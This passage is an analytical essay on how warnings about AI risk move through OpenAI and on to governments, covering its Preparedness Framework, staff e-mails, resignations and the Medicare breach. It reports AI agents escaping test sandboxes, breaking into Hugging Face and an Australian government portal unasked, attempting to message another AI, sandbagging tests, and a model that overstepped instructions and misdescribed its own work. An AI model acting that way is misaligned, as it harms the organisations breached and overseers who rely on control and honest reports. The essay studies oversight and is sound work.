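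2. The Safety Advisory Group, whose members are OpenAI leaders from several departments, recommends safeguards.
3. The company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation.
4. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions.

Under OpenAI's framework, a model that could help a novice make a known biological weapon reaches the High threshold, and OpenAI may not release it without strong safeguards. A model that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new biological weapon reaches the Critical threshold. OpenAI then needs safeguards even during development, and must halt development until it has specified those safeguards.

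In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, which explains how it complies with Californian and European law and keeps this framework as the foundation of its approach. In the framework's footnotes, OpenAI credits Anthropic with a similar system of written reports on capabilities and safeguards, and Meta with some of the criteria for choosing which dangers to track.

The framework supplies some of a warning's five parts in advance. It defines a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, and it attaches an action to each threshold. An evaluator therefore doesn't have to persuade an executive that a Critical result matters, or think of a remedy. But the framework still expresses the likelihood of harm in words. A High ability is one that "significantly" increases a risk, and safeguards must "sufficiently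 minimize" that risk, so the company's leaders have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

A test result can also understate the risk before anyone reports it. The framework lists "sandbagging", where a model behaves differently in a test than in real use, as a subject for further research. Staff who find it should use a test that gets around it or assume the model's abilities are at the top of the plausible range.

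The thresholds cover what a model can do, so an employee who worries that the tests themselves are unsafe has no score to report and has to persuade someone that there is a problem.

### Two e-mails about monitoring

In the summer of 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of the isolated environment where staff were testing them, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. They accessed the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

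Months earlier, two employees had e-mailed top executives to say they worried that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said the company added no security measures. Sheera Frenkel, Dustin Volz and Dylan Freedman revealed the exchange in the New York Times in September 2026, and DT Next republished their report as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*.

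Two OpenAI employees also told the reporters that staff had raised concerns about the tests for months and had asked about weaknesses in the software OpenAI used to manage day-to-day safety. They said the company dismissed these questions or acted on them too slowly. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, replied that the company takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. He acknowledged "a need to move faster" on security and said OpenAI had slowed some AI development.

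The reporters saw the messages, which are stronger evidence than recollection alone. But the employees are anonymous, and the newspaper is suing OpenAI over copyright. Pusateri's published comments neither confirm nor deny the exchange.

OpenAI has since confirmed a gap in its monitoring. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) explains that the company had concentrated on models in internal use and on its most advanced training runs, which it considered the riskiest. It had not monitored every run in which a model could use software tools. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym, so the safety test itself created a danger, much as NASA's leak test had damaged the shuttle's seals.

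Better monitoring might have prevented the break-in, if somebody had responded to the alert. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes how OpenAI replayed the recorded activity through its new monitoring system. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. However, OpenAI built this system after it knew what the agents had done, and the two employees may have had something simpler in mind.

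### Why this looks like overruling

The employees e-mailed OpenAI's executives directly, so no intermediary could soften the warning. The executives replied and gave a reason for going ahead. On this evidence they overruled the warning, although the New York Times headline says that OpenAI "ignored" the employees.

The e-mails may still have been weak when staff sent them. The newspaper has not published their full text, so readers can't tell whether they included a likelihood, a possible harm or a deadline. If staff wrote only that monitoring was inadequate, the executives had to guess how likely an escape was and what it might lead to.

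The classification also depends on who the decision-maker was. Employees told the reporters that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its head of information security, make many of the daily decisions about security, and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, is not closely involved. The report doesn't name the executives who replied or mention whether the board's safety committee heard of the concern. If the committee didn't hear of it, executives overruled the warning and it was also blocked on its way to the board, as happened to the engineers' objections before the Challenger launch.

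Whether the executives made a reasonable decision depends on the harm they had in mind. Suppose, using invented figures, that a month's delay would have cost OpenAI $400 million. For a severe harm of the kind the framework defines, costing perhaps $200 billion, the delay would have been worthwhile if it removed a risk of more than 1 in 500. For a break-in that would cost $40 million to put right, the delay would have been too expensive even if the break-in was otherwise certain.

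The executives probably also had less disruptive options than a long delay, such as monitoring the hacking tests first. OpenAI now estimates that monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the monitored models use. That is a substantial amount, but a company can provide it without stopping all its tests.

The reported reply also conflicts with an earlier promise. In May 2024, Altman and Brockman wrote that they were not sure when new models would reach their safety bar, and that "it's ok if that pushes out release timelines" (Axios, *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*, 2024).

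### What happened to reports from outsiders

Independent security researchers had nothing to fear from OpenAI's managers, but some also had trouble getting attention. In July 2026 the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that it had used an AI model from Anthropic to find a way into OpenAI's systems that would have let its researchers read employees' internal messages. Stuckey wrote in a shared channel that it was "pretty sad" the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500.

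Mohan Pedhapati, one of the researchers, said they felt OpenAI was angry with them. The experiments on the "deaf effect" found that people pay less attention to a messenger they see as an opponent, and someone who has just broken into a company's systems is easy to see as one. But OpenAI eventually accepted this warning, and a working demonstration is much harder to dismiss than a worry about what might happen.

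In September the Objective-See Foundation, a non-profit that studies security and privacy, reported a flaw that could expose a user's entire ChatGPT history on a compromised device. The report stalled in OpenAI's official bug-reporting programme and reached the right engineers only after Patrick Wardle, an analyst at the foundation, contacted Stuckey and friends at the company. They responded well, and OpenAI fixed the flaw and paid the foundation $500.

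The report stalled before it reached anyone who could act on it, so this was closer to blocking than the employees' e-mails were. A researcher without friends at OpenAI might have waited much longer. Both cases concerned ordinary software flaws, which engineers can reproduce and repair, so they are only indirect evidence of how the company handles doubts about its models.

### A safety employee's resignation

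David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 after three and a half years. He had helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of advanced models, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. In an essay in The Atlantic, he argued that OpenAI's culture was broken and that the company was sprinting from one launch to the next without enough care.

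Robinson mainly criticised what OpenAI calls "iterative deployment", which means releasing a system, looking for problems and strengthening the safeguards in response. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his warning that this "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as systems become more capable. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster. People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace* reports that he thought the problem lay deeper than particular rules or laws.

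Iterative deployment has some merit. Real use exposes faults that no laboratory test would find, and OpenAI improved its monitoring after the Hugging Face break-in. But the method works only if failures are small enough to repair, and a run of successful launches, like the space shuttle's safe flights, is poor evidence that the next failure will be small.

Warnings also get lost at nuclear plants and airlines, as TEPCO's tsunami estimate and the crash of flight 901 showed. Robinson's comparison is more useful as an argument about the burden of proof. A regulator expects a reactor's owner to show that the reactor is safe before switching it on, whereas under iterative deployment some evidence of danger appears only after the release.

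OpenAI answered that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds back models when necessary. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, Robinson said he should have stayed and fought for a fundamental change, but that the pace of work made this next to impossible. A company can lose warnings this way without anyone rejecting them, because staff busy with the next launch have no time to argue for them.

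### The dispute over the Preparedness team

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether models could cause catastrophic harm and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, a few weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the company described the change as streamlining before it sold shares to the public.

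An OpenAI spokesperson then denied that the Preparedness team had been disbanded. The company said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. OpenAI and the newspaper agree that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for separate subjects, but they disagree about whether the Preparedness team still exists.

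The reporting lines matter more for a warning than the name does. Constantin argued that no single team now has an overview. That could leave a gap like the one at Air New Zealand, where nobody had the job of comparing the pilots' briefing with the aircraft's computer. A biology specialist and a hacking specialist might each find a model acceptable without noticing that it could combine the two abilities. But Jain may have that overview, and a warning passes through fewer people when the specialist reports directly to the head of safety.

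Specialists may also find it harder to object if they work in a team responsible for meeting a release date. NASA's safety staff were in a similar position because the programmes they checked also funded them. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that a safety leader, Johannes Heidecke, had recently left OpenAI, as had its ethics chief and its chief futurist. Departures like these can break informal connections between staff.

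Results from OpenAI's own tests still reached its leaders after the reorganisation. Over the next two months, the company paused work on one model and cancelled the release of another because of those results.

### Earlier disputes at OpenAI

OpenAI's board removed Altman as chief executive in November 2023 and reinstated him within a week, after a mass revolt by employees. Fortune (2025) attributes the dismissal to concerns about his leadership and his communication with the board, particularly about AI safety. WilmerHale, the law firm that later reviewed the episode for OpenAI, attributed it to a loss of trust, not to concerns about product safety. On either account, directors believed they could not rely on what he told them. A board committee that oversees safety decisions has the same difficulty if it gets its information from the executives who made those decisions.

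In May 2024 Jan Leike resigned as co-leader of OpenAI's team working on the long-term control of advanced AI. He wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*). OpenAI disbanded the team. That year a member of the company's Preparedness team told reporters that staff had completed the safety tests for the GPT-4o model in one week. In a story carried by the Sun Journal, the employee said that the time was sufficient but "squeezed", and that this was not the best way to do the work. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, though the launch had been stressful.

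In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish those who went public when other routes had failed. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised the signatories for giving few details of what they had seen. Confidentiality agreements may partly explain why they gave so few, but a warning without a specific hazard gives executives and officials little to investigate.

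### Models and training runs that OpenAI held back

OpenAI has also acted on unwelcome findings, somewhat to its own disadvantage. Much of the evidence comes from three months in 2026, and several of these decisions concerned Astra, a model with strong hacking abilities.

| When in 2026 | What OpenAI found | What it held back | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the Hugging Face break-in | Its models could escape from a test environment | Training of models meant for release, for two weeks, and its largest planned training run for longer | The largest run restarted on 28 August |
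| 7 August | Tests could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for hacking | Internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules | OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released Astra that month |
| September | A model got past new safeguards and reached the internet | Training of its most advanced models | OpenAI began an extensive review |
| 28 September | GPT-6.1 Astra overstepped its instructions and described its own work badly | Public release of the model | OpenAI did not say whether it would keep testing the model internally |

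The August decision on Astra is the best example of the framework working as intended. OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) the day after reaching its conclusion, which rested on expert assessments and test results from the previous few days. The finding was no more precise than many dismissed warnings, but the framework had already linked the Critical threshold to an action. The people who wanted to continue had to show that they met the stricter rules, unlike at Thiokol, where the engineers who wanted to stop had to prove that the boosters would fail.

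OpenAI has built a similar burden of proof into its monitoring. When the system raises its highest-level alert, staff have 30 minutes to prove that it is a false alarm. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity, and they don't first have to persuade an executive about the release date.

By refusing to release GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI also gave up an improvement over its earlier models. The new model was less prone to "laziness", or giving up when a task becomes difficult, but it did not meet the standard for staying within its authority. Jain explained that developers have to balance these two goals. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Cancels Release Of Newest Model Due To Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the decision the day before its annual developer conference, when a new model would have attracted a lot of attention.

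Withholding a model from the public removes only part of the danger, because the model can still escape during internal testing. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* points out that most of the known incidents happened during OpenAI's internal tests, not while customers were using its products.

The timing also limits the conclusions. OpenAI paused training after the Hugging Face break-in because harm had already occurred, whereas the two employees had asked for better monitoring beforehand. The later decisions did respond to test results, but journalists and politicians were watching the company closely by then, so those decisions are weaker evidence of how its executives would treat an unwelcome result under less scrutiny.

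A company's tests can also mislead it into thinking a model is safer than it is, even when it acts on the results. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) called Astra the company's most aligned model so far, meaning that it best followed its developers' intentions. In tests based on the Hugging Face incident, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack surrounding systems 56 percent of the time, while Astra never did. Four weeks later, the AI Security Institute, a British government body, reported that Astra had spontaneously carried out cyberattacks in simulations significantly more often than Sol.

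The two sets of tests may have measured different situations, and nothing suggests that anyone at OpenAI softened the results. But executives who saw only the company's figures would have had little reason to expect the institute's. A score of zero also does not rule out attacks. A model that attacks in 3 percent of cases has about a 5 percent chance of showing no attacks in 100 tests, and a popular model performs far more than 100 tasks.

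Other companies have also held models back. ITPro notes that Anthropic offered Claude Mythos only to approved organisations, and that OpenAI withheld an early model in 2019 as too dangerous. OpenAI published that model, GPT-2, in full nine months later, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The fear now looks like a false alarm, but the delay gave OpenAI time to look for misuse and did it little harm.

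### Companies that publish their own failures

Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during tests, and Google and Meta have reported similar incidents. OpenAI also acted against its own interest when it disclosed its monitoring gap, because the disclosure supported what the two employees had reportedly told the executives. These companies were therefore willing to publish at least some unwelcome findings.

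A company can publish findings without disclosing everything. In a September letter to OpenAI, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) cited a report that the company had set the terms of an outside audit of the Hugging Face incident. The auditors, METR and Redwood, could see data from only one week of the agents' activity. Later that month, an independent group of engineers and researchers found more troubling behaviour, including attempts by the agents to send messages to Anthropic's Claude. A later review by OpenAI found other cases of unauthorised internet access that the company had missed at the time.

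An incomplete report can therefore result from ignorance as well as concealment. OpenAI could not have told its board or the public about escapes that its monitoring had not detected. Better monitoring would have given executives more to disclose, so a company worried about its reputation might be slow to pay for it.

### How leaks and departures bias the record

Employees are more likely to leak a warning that executives rejected than one they accepted. Suppose staff at a company give executives 400 warnings, and the executives accept 300 and reject 100. If employees tell journalists about 1 percent of the accepted warnings and 10 percent of the rejected ones, the public learns of 3 accepted warnings and 10 rejected ones. A newspaper reader would conclude that the company rejects about three-quarters of its warnings, when it rejects a quarter.

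Departures have a similar effect. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports a count by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee. By August 2024, he found, nearly half the OpenAI staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months. People who are satisfied with a company's safety work have less reason to resign and little reason to write an essay about it. Those who leave may also disagree with the company's general direction without having seen anyone suppress a warning. The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* quotes Altman giving an explanation of this kind, that "my vibes don't really fit" with much of traditional AI safety.

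Other pressures make the record too favourable to companies. In a letter to Altman, Warren and Trahan, two members of the US Congress, noted that OpenAI once required departing employees to accept a lifelong ban on criticising it or lose the shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice in 2024 after it became public. Until then, the people with the most to report could also be those who would lose the most money by speaking out. Current employees who own shares have a similar reason to keep quiet before a public share sale, even if no contract forbids them to speak.

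Employees also risk their jobs if they leak. Bot Mutiny mentions a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. The dismissals may have been justified, since a company has to protect its secrets, but they could still deter colleagues from talking to reporters. A fall in leaks would therefore not show that staff had fewer concerns.

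Companies also choose what to publish. Announcing a cancelled release makes a company look careful, but a concern that an executive dismissed in a two-line e-mail usually stays private. Leaks and announcements therefore show outsiders some of the worst and best decisions, but few of the ordinary ones.

Interviews with staff who have neither resigned nor contacted a journalist would help fill that gap. In November 2026 OpenAI began letting four outside organisations carry out assessments from inside the company, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists discussions with employees as part of the arrangements. Assessors could ask for the concerns staff raised before a release and compare them with what the Safety Advisory Group, the executives and the board committee received.

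## Warnings about AI on their way to governments and legislators

Officials seldom see a frontier AI company's test results unless the company sends them. An evaluator's warning may pass through a safety group, executives and lawyers before it leaves the company. Once an agency receives the warning, it still has to reach the agency's analysts, then a minister, and then a legislature. A few jurisdictions, including California and the European Union, require companies to report some dangers. Elsewhere, companies mostly decide for themselves whether to tell the government.

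### What governments don't see

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists what companies would have to disclose before officials could judge the risks for themselves.

| Kind of information | Examples | Who would receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Development and use | Plans for coming training runs, and how customers use a model | Governments |
| Risks and harms | Test results, dangerous abilities, accidents and near misses | Governments, other developers and independent experts |
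| Safeguards | Monitoring, security rules, and procedures that failed or that the company never adopted | Governments, other developers and independent experts |

Officials had little of this information at the time. The AI Incident Database held more than 2,000 reports, but it covered only harms that deployed AI systems had caused, not near misses or risks that someone had foreseen. It would have excluded a case in which an agent broke into a website during a company's internal tests. Kolt and his co-authors, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind, thought the shortage of information had already affected legislation. Early drafts of the EU's AI Act did not mention general-purpose models.

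In 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to give the US government the results of their red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model do harm. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Companies had also voluntarily promised to share information, but each company decides what counts as keeping its promise. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of Microsoft's Bing Chat, which threatened some of its users in February 2023. Microsoft fixed the fault but never published a report on what had gone wrong.

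Kolt and colleagues say that a government office receiving more reports also needs the security to protect them, the expertise to understand them, the authority to act on them, and enough independence to act impartially. They suggest that cybersecurity and biosecurity agencies might each take the reports on their own subject, since no single office is likely to understand them all.

### The Medicare breach

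In June 2026 OpenAI was testing an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models. Its task was to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare, and copied public and non-public data.

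| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 55 |
| 10 September | OpenAI e-mails a public mailbox at Services Australia | 84 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the e-mail in a daily check | 85 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw and tell Australia's signals intelligence agency | 89 |
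| About 19 September | The prime minister's office hears of it | 93 |
| 22 September | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing | 96 |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announces the breach | 98 |

Nobody knew about the breach for up to 55 of the 93 days before the news reached Albanese's office. OpenAI then took at least 29 days to report it, and the Australian government took another nine to pass the news to his office. A legal deadline would have shortened only OpenAI's delay in reporting. The breach went undetected at first because OpenAI's and Services Australia's monitoring both missed it. OpenAI found it only because the Hugging Face break-in had prompted a review of earlier tests.

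Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day on that review, which involved searching about 50 petabytes of records, and had told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents involving its agents. No government could have done this search itself, because only OpenAI had the records.

### Two warnings in one e-mail

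OpenAI explained in its e-mail that a model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without a password, and had read program files and created a small test file. It wrote that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records, and offered a briefing. But OpenAI described the matter as a "security vulnerability" and sent the e-mail to a mailbox where the public reports such flaws. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible, later said that staff checked the mailbox once a day and that it attracted hoaxes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*.

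The agency's staff treated the e-mail as the kind of message the mailbox was for. They spent several days checking that the flaw was real, and their head of information security told other executives about "a potential vulnerability". The phrase was accurate and properly cautious, but it described only a weakness in one website. Ministers were far more concerned that an AI agent had exploited the weakness without anyone asking it to. In KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026), the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, compares the agent to someone climbing a fence and says, "It wasn't asked to. That's our concern here."

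The e-mail therefore contained two warnings, one about a faulty server and one about the behaviour of AI agents. The server warning went straight to the people who could fix the fault. The warning about AI agents was relevant to the national AI and cybersecurity offices, which also heard nothing for nine days.

OpenAI had an earlier chance to tell a senior politician about the breach. Sam Altman met Marles, then acting prime minister, in early September and did not mention it, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). If Altman knew about the breach, he kept it from the government. He may not have known, which would mean the warning had not reached the top of his company three weeks after staff recorded it.

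### Why OpenAI waited

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected. Asked why nobody had contacted ministers, he said staff saw "a technical situation" and wanted to reach their technical counterparts (KBC, *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*). He apologised for both decisions and said it was better to inform people even with partial information.

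TEPCO's managers also waited for a fuller study before acting on the tsunami estimate, but they had to consider an expensive seawall, while OpenAI only had to send a message. An early message might have contained mistakes, and agencies soon stop reading reports from a company that reports every suspicious log entry. But by 12 August OpenAI knew enough to record the incident. If it had told the agency then, the agency could have started checking its own server that day.

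The delay seems to have done little harm. The portal held aggregate statistics, and Marles called the files "not particularly sensitive". But the flaw remained open for anyone else to find while OpenAI investigated, and 29 days is now a long time to leave a flaw open. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said that attackers now exploit a newly detected weakness within about 10 hours, compared with two and a half years in the past, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

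OpenAI has since become faster at warning governments. It began monitoring models in real time during training, and when another agent broke into a New South Wales government system around the end of September, it alerted the state within 48 hours. OpenAI was already under investigation in Australia by then, so it might be slower to warn a government that was paying less attention.

### What Australia did next

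On 10 November, Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations from a review by several government agencies. The wording of the third became firmer as it was repeated. It originally advised the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Albanese told reporters that the recommendations "include mandatory AI company reporting", and The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reported that the government would require it. Ministers had good reason to sound decisive, because the public was angry and the costs would fall mainly on foreign companies.

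The government also plans an AI safety regulator with the power to test models and impose large penalties, and intends to introduce legislation in 2027. It is considering a criminal offence of failing to prevent an AI system from causing harm. Police have not investigated OpenAI, because nobody formally reported a crime.

Penalties could discourage the reports the government wants. Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not written, so silence would probably have spared the company a public rebuke and a parliamentary hearing. The government expects to protect companies from some penalties if they report promptly. This matches Levitt and Snyder's model, which requires paying more for an early warning than for a failure that nobody reported.

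Members of parliament received less than ministers did. The government published the review's recommendations but not its findings, so legislators can see the proposed changes without the full account of what went wrong. Newspapers had reported the main delays in September, but more of the correspondence came out only in November, when Gallagher released almost 100 pages at Senator Fatima Payman's request. The pages showed that staff had worried about OpenAI announcing the breach before the government was ready.

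### A warning about encryption

Another warning from AI companies reached the top of the US government much more smoothly. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

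The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the government's most sensitive networks, had already urged the owners and suppliers of those networks on 2 December to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, a set of newer methods designed to withstand future quantum computers. These methods rest on different mathematics, so the weaknesses don't affect them. Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed three days later that the government's announcement referred to their discoveries.

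It helped that mathematicians could check the finding, that a remedy already existed, and that an agency was responsible for recommending it. But the Medicare breach had much the same advantages. Technicians could examine the server, they knew how to close a portal, and Services Australia was responsible for it. The two cases differed more in who had something to lose.

| | Medicare breach | Weak cryptography |
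|---|---|---|
| Whose fault it was | OpenAI's agent had broken in, and the agency had not noticed | Nobody's, because the flaws had always existed in the mathematics |
| What the discovery suggested about the company | It could not control its own agent | Its models were exceptionally good at mathematics |
| Whom the company told first | A public mailbox | Senior parts of the US government, which it continued to consult |
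| What the recipient had to do | Establish what had happened, then explain it to the public | Bring forward a change it already wanted |

This comparison relies partly on the companies' own word. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that the companies will not publish exact timelines for their discoveries, so outsiders cannot check how long "promptly" was. The delay before OpenAI wrote to Australia became public only because the Australian government objected.

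Neither company named an algorithm or described its methods in the public warning, because those details might help an attacker. A bank that reads the joint statement can learn what the hazard is and what action is requested, but not which of its own systems are exposed. Leaving out the details weakened the warning for the bank, though it probably made everyone safer.

Even here, how severe the threat seemed depended on which notice someone read. On 2 December the NSA and two other federal bodies said jointly that they saw no immediate and widespread threat. On the same day the NSA alone called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. Both can be true, because a threat may be serious without being immediate, and the NSA was addressing people who guard state secrets. An official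 who saw only the joint notice could still reasonably have set the matter aside until the new year.

### A warning that reached a prime minister

In late November 2026, experts at Britain's AI Security Institute told the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that on the current course AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee ...". ASPI's *Early Edition* (2026), citing The Guardian, reports that Burnham responded by calling for "global guardrails" and saying that humans must remain in control of the technology.

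In this case, government specialists briefed the head of government, and he repeated their concern in public. The published sentence contains only one of the five parts of a warning, the hazard. "Could" gives no usable likelihood, and the sentence leaves out what harm would follow, how soon, and what Burnham should do. The private briefing may well have covered all of these.

When a cyberattack in the same period locked people out of the benefits system, Burnham responded differently. He told members of parliament that AI had enabled the attack, and ordered an urgent investigation and a review of departments' defences. He could instruct departments to do both, but a prime minister who wants global guardrails has to persuade other governments first, and a better-written warning would not have changed that.

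### When the person warning has something to gain

On 23 September 2026, the day before Australians learned of the Medicare breach, Altman and the heads of other major AI companies asked the United Nations to find a way to regulate the technology they were building. Listeners could take this as unusually candid, since few industries ask for regulation, or they could suspect an attempt at regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules that govern it for its own benefit. Large companies can afford lawyers and safety tests that would ruin a small competitor, and warning that a product is dangerously powerful also advertises its power.

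How far to discount such a warning depends on how likely the company would be to give it if the danger were not real. To take invented figures, suppose an official thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a danger exists. If a disinterested engineer would raise the alarm in 90 percent of cases where the danger exists and 5 percent where it doesn't, the engineer's warning should raise the official's estimate to 67 percent. If a company that gains from the publicity would raise the alarm in 90 percent and 60 percent of those cases, its warning should raise the estimate only to 14 percent. A warning from a company that gains by giving it can therefore be weak evidence even when the company sincerely believes it. But the warning still raises the estimate, so an official who dismisses a danger because a company warned about it is making a mistake.

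Suspicion is less reasonable when the recipient can check the claim. The US government did not have to trust Anthropic and OpenAI about cryptography, because specialists could examine the mathematics. Suspicion is also less reasonable when the warning burdens the company that gives it. Both companies moved the deadline for replacing their own cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027, which they would have had little reason to do if they didn't believe the finding.

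By the same test, support for a regulation can be very weak evidence in its favour. OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it would welcome mandatory reporting of incidents, but by then it had apologised for a late report and the government was already considering such a law. AI companies also wanted Australia to relax its copyright rules so that they could train models on books and music, which gave them good reason to please its politicians. OpenAI's support therefore adds little to the case for mandatory reporting, though none of this counts against the idea.

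An official can also consider a company's warning about a danger separately from the remedy it proposes. A company may know more than anyone else about what its models can do but still be the wrong adviser on which rules should apply to its competitors. A minister could take the test results from the company and ask someone else to draft the law.

People who play down a danger may have interests too. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, argued that governments should meet a high standard of evidence before adopting far-reaching AI rules. Casper and colleagues found that five of the seventeen had company ties that the article did not disclose. The five included a vice-president at Meta and several founders of AI businesses. A note added later told readers that some affiliations were missing but did not name them. These ties don't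 refute the argument, but an official weighing the article as independent scientific advice would have wanted to know about them.

### What happened to California's safety bill

A warning that reaches a legislature has little effect until it becomes a rule, and legislators bargain over rules. In 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047, a bill based on warnings that the largest AI models might help cause mass casualties. The legislature passed the bill, the governor vetoed it, and a narrower bill, SB 53, became law a year later.

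| Version | Risk it named | What it required of developers | What had gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 before its final amendments | Mass casualties from weapons, or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks or from models acting with little oversight | "Reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause such harm, the ability to shut it down, and outside audits | |
| SB 1047 as passed in August 2024 | The same | "Reasonable care" instead of assurance, with shutdown and audits kept | A new state agency for frontier models, perjury penalties, and much of the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm occurred |
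| SB 53 as signed in September 2025 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, including from a model that escapes its developer's control | Published safety frameworks and reports on new models, notice to the state of serious incidents, and protection for staff who report dangers | The duty to withhold an unreasonably dangerous model, the shutdown requirement and the compulsory audits |

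The hazard was still described at every stage, and SB 53 specifically mentions a model escaping its developer's control, which SB 1047 covered less directly. But the action requested became weaker. SB 1047 would have required companies to prevent a catastrophe, whereas SB 53 mainly requires them to explain publicly how they plan to prevent one.

This was mostly political disagreement rather than dilution. Legislators and the governor could read the original bill, and its supporters and opponents debated it openly for months. It would have been dilution if someone had given legislators a milder account of the danger so that a less demanding remedy looked sufficient.

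Governor Gavin Newsom explained his veto in writing. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he rejected the bill's remedy. He objected that the bill applied only to the largest and most expensive models, although a smaller one might be just as dangerous in the wrong place, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. He also wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science".

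Zoe Lofgren and several other members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties or help create harmful weapons. They had evidently received the warning but thought the harm too unlikely or too uncertain to justify the bill. They also raised the possible effect on American competitiveness. Such letters are a useful record of what legislators believe, though a politician who opposes a bill for economic reasons may find it easier to criticise the evidence.

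SB 53's title may still weaken the warning for people who first encounter the law later. SB 1047 had "safe and secure" in its title, but SB 53 is called the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. An official who knows only that title could think the law is about openness and never learn that it concerns events that might kill more than 50 people.

### How much evidence to demand

Newsom and Lofgren took a side in a wider argument about how much proof governments need before they regulate AI. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say that estimates of the probability of a disaster from very advanced AI are not meaningful, because there are no past cases to check them against. Martin Casado, a technology investor, wrote in 2024 that governments should keep their existing rules until they understood what risks AI adds to those of ordinary computer systems.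 He thought the discussion was still largely about research questions and hypotheticals.

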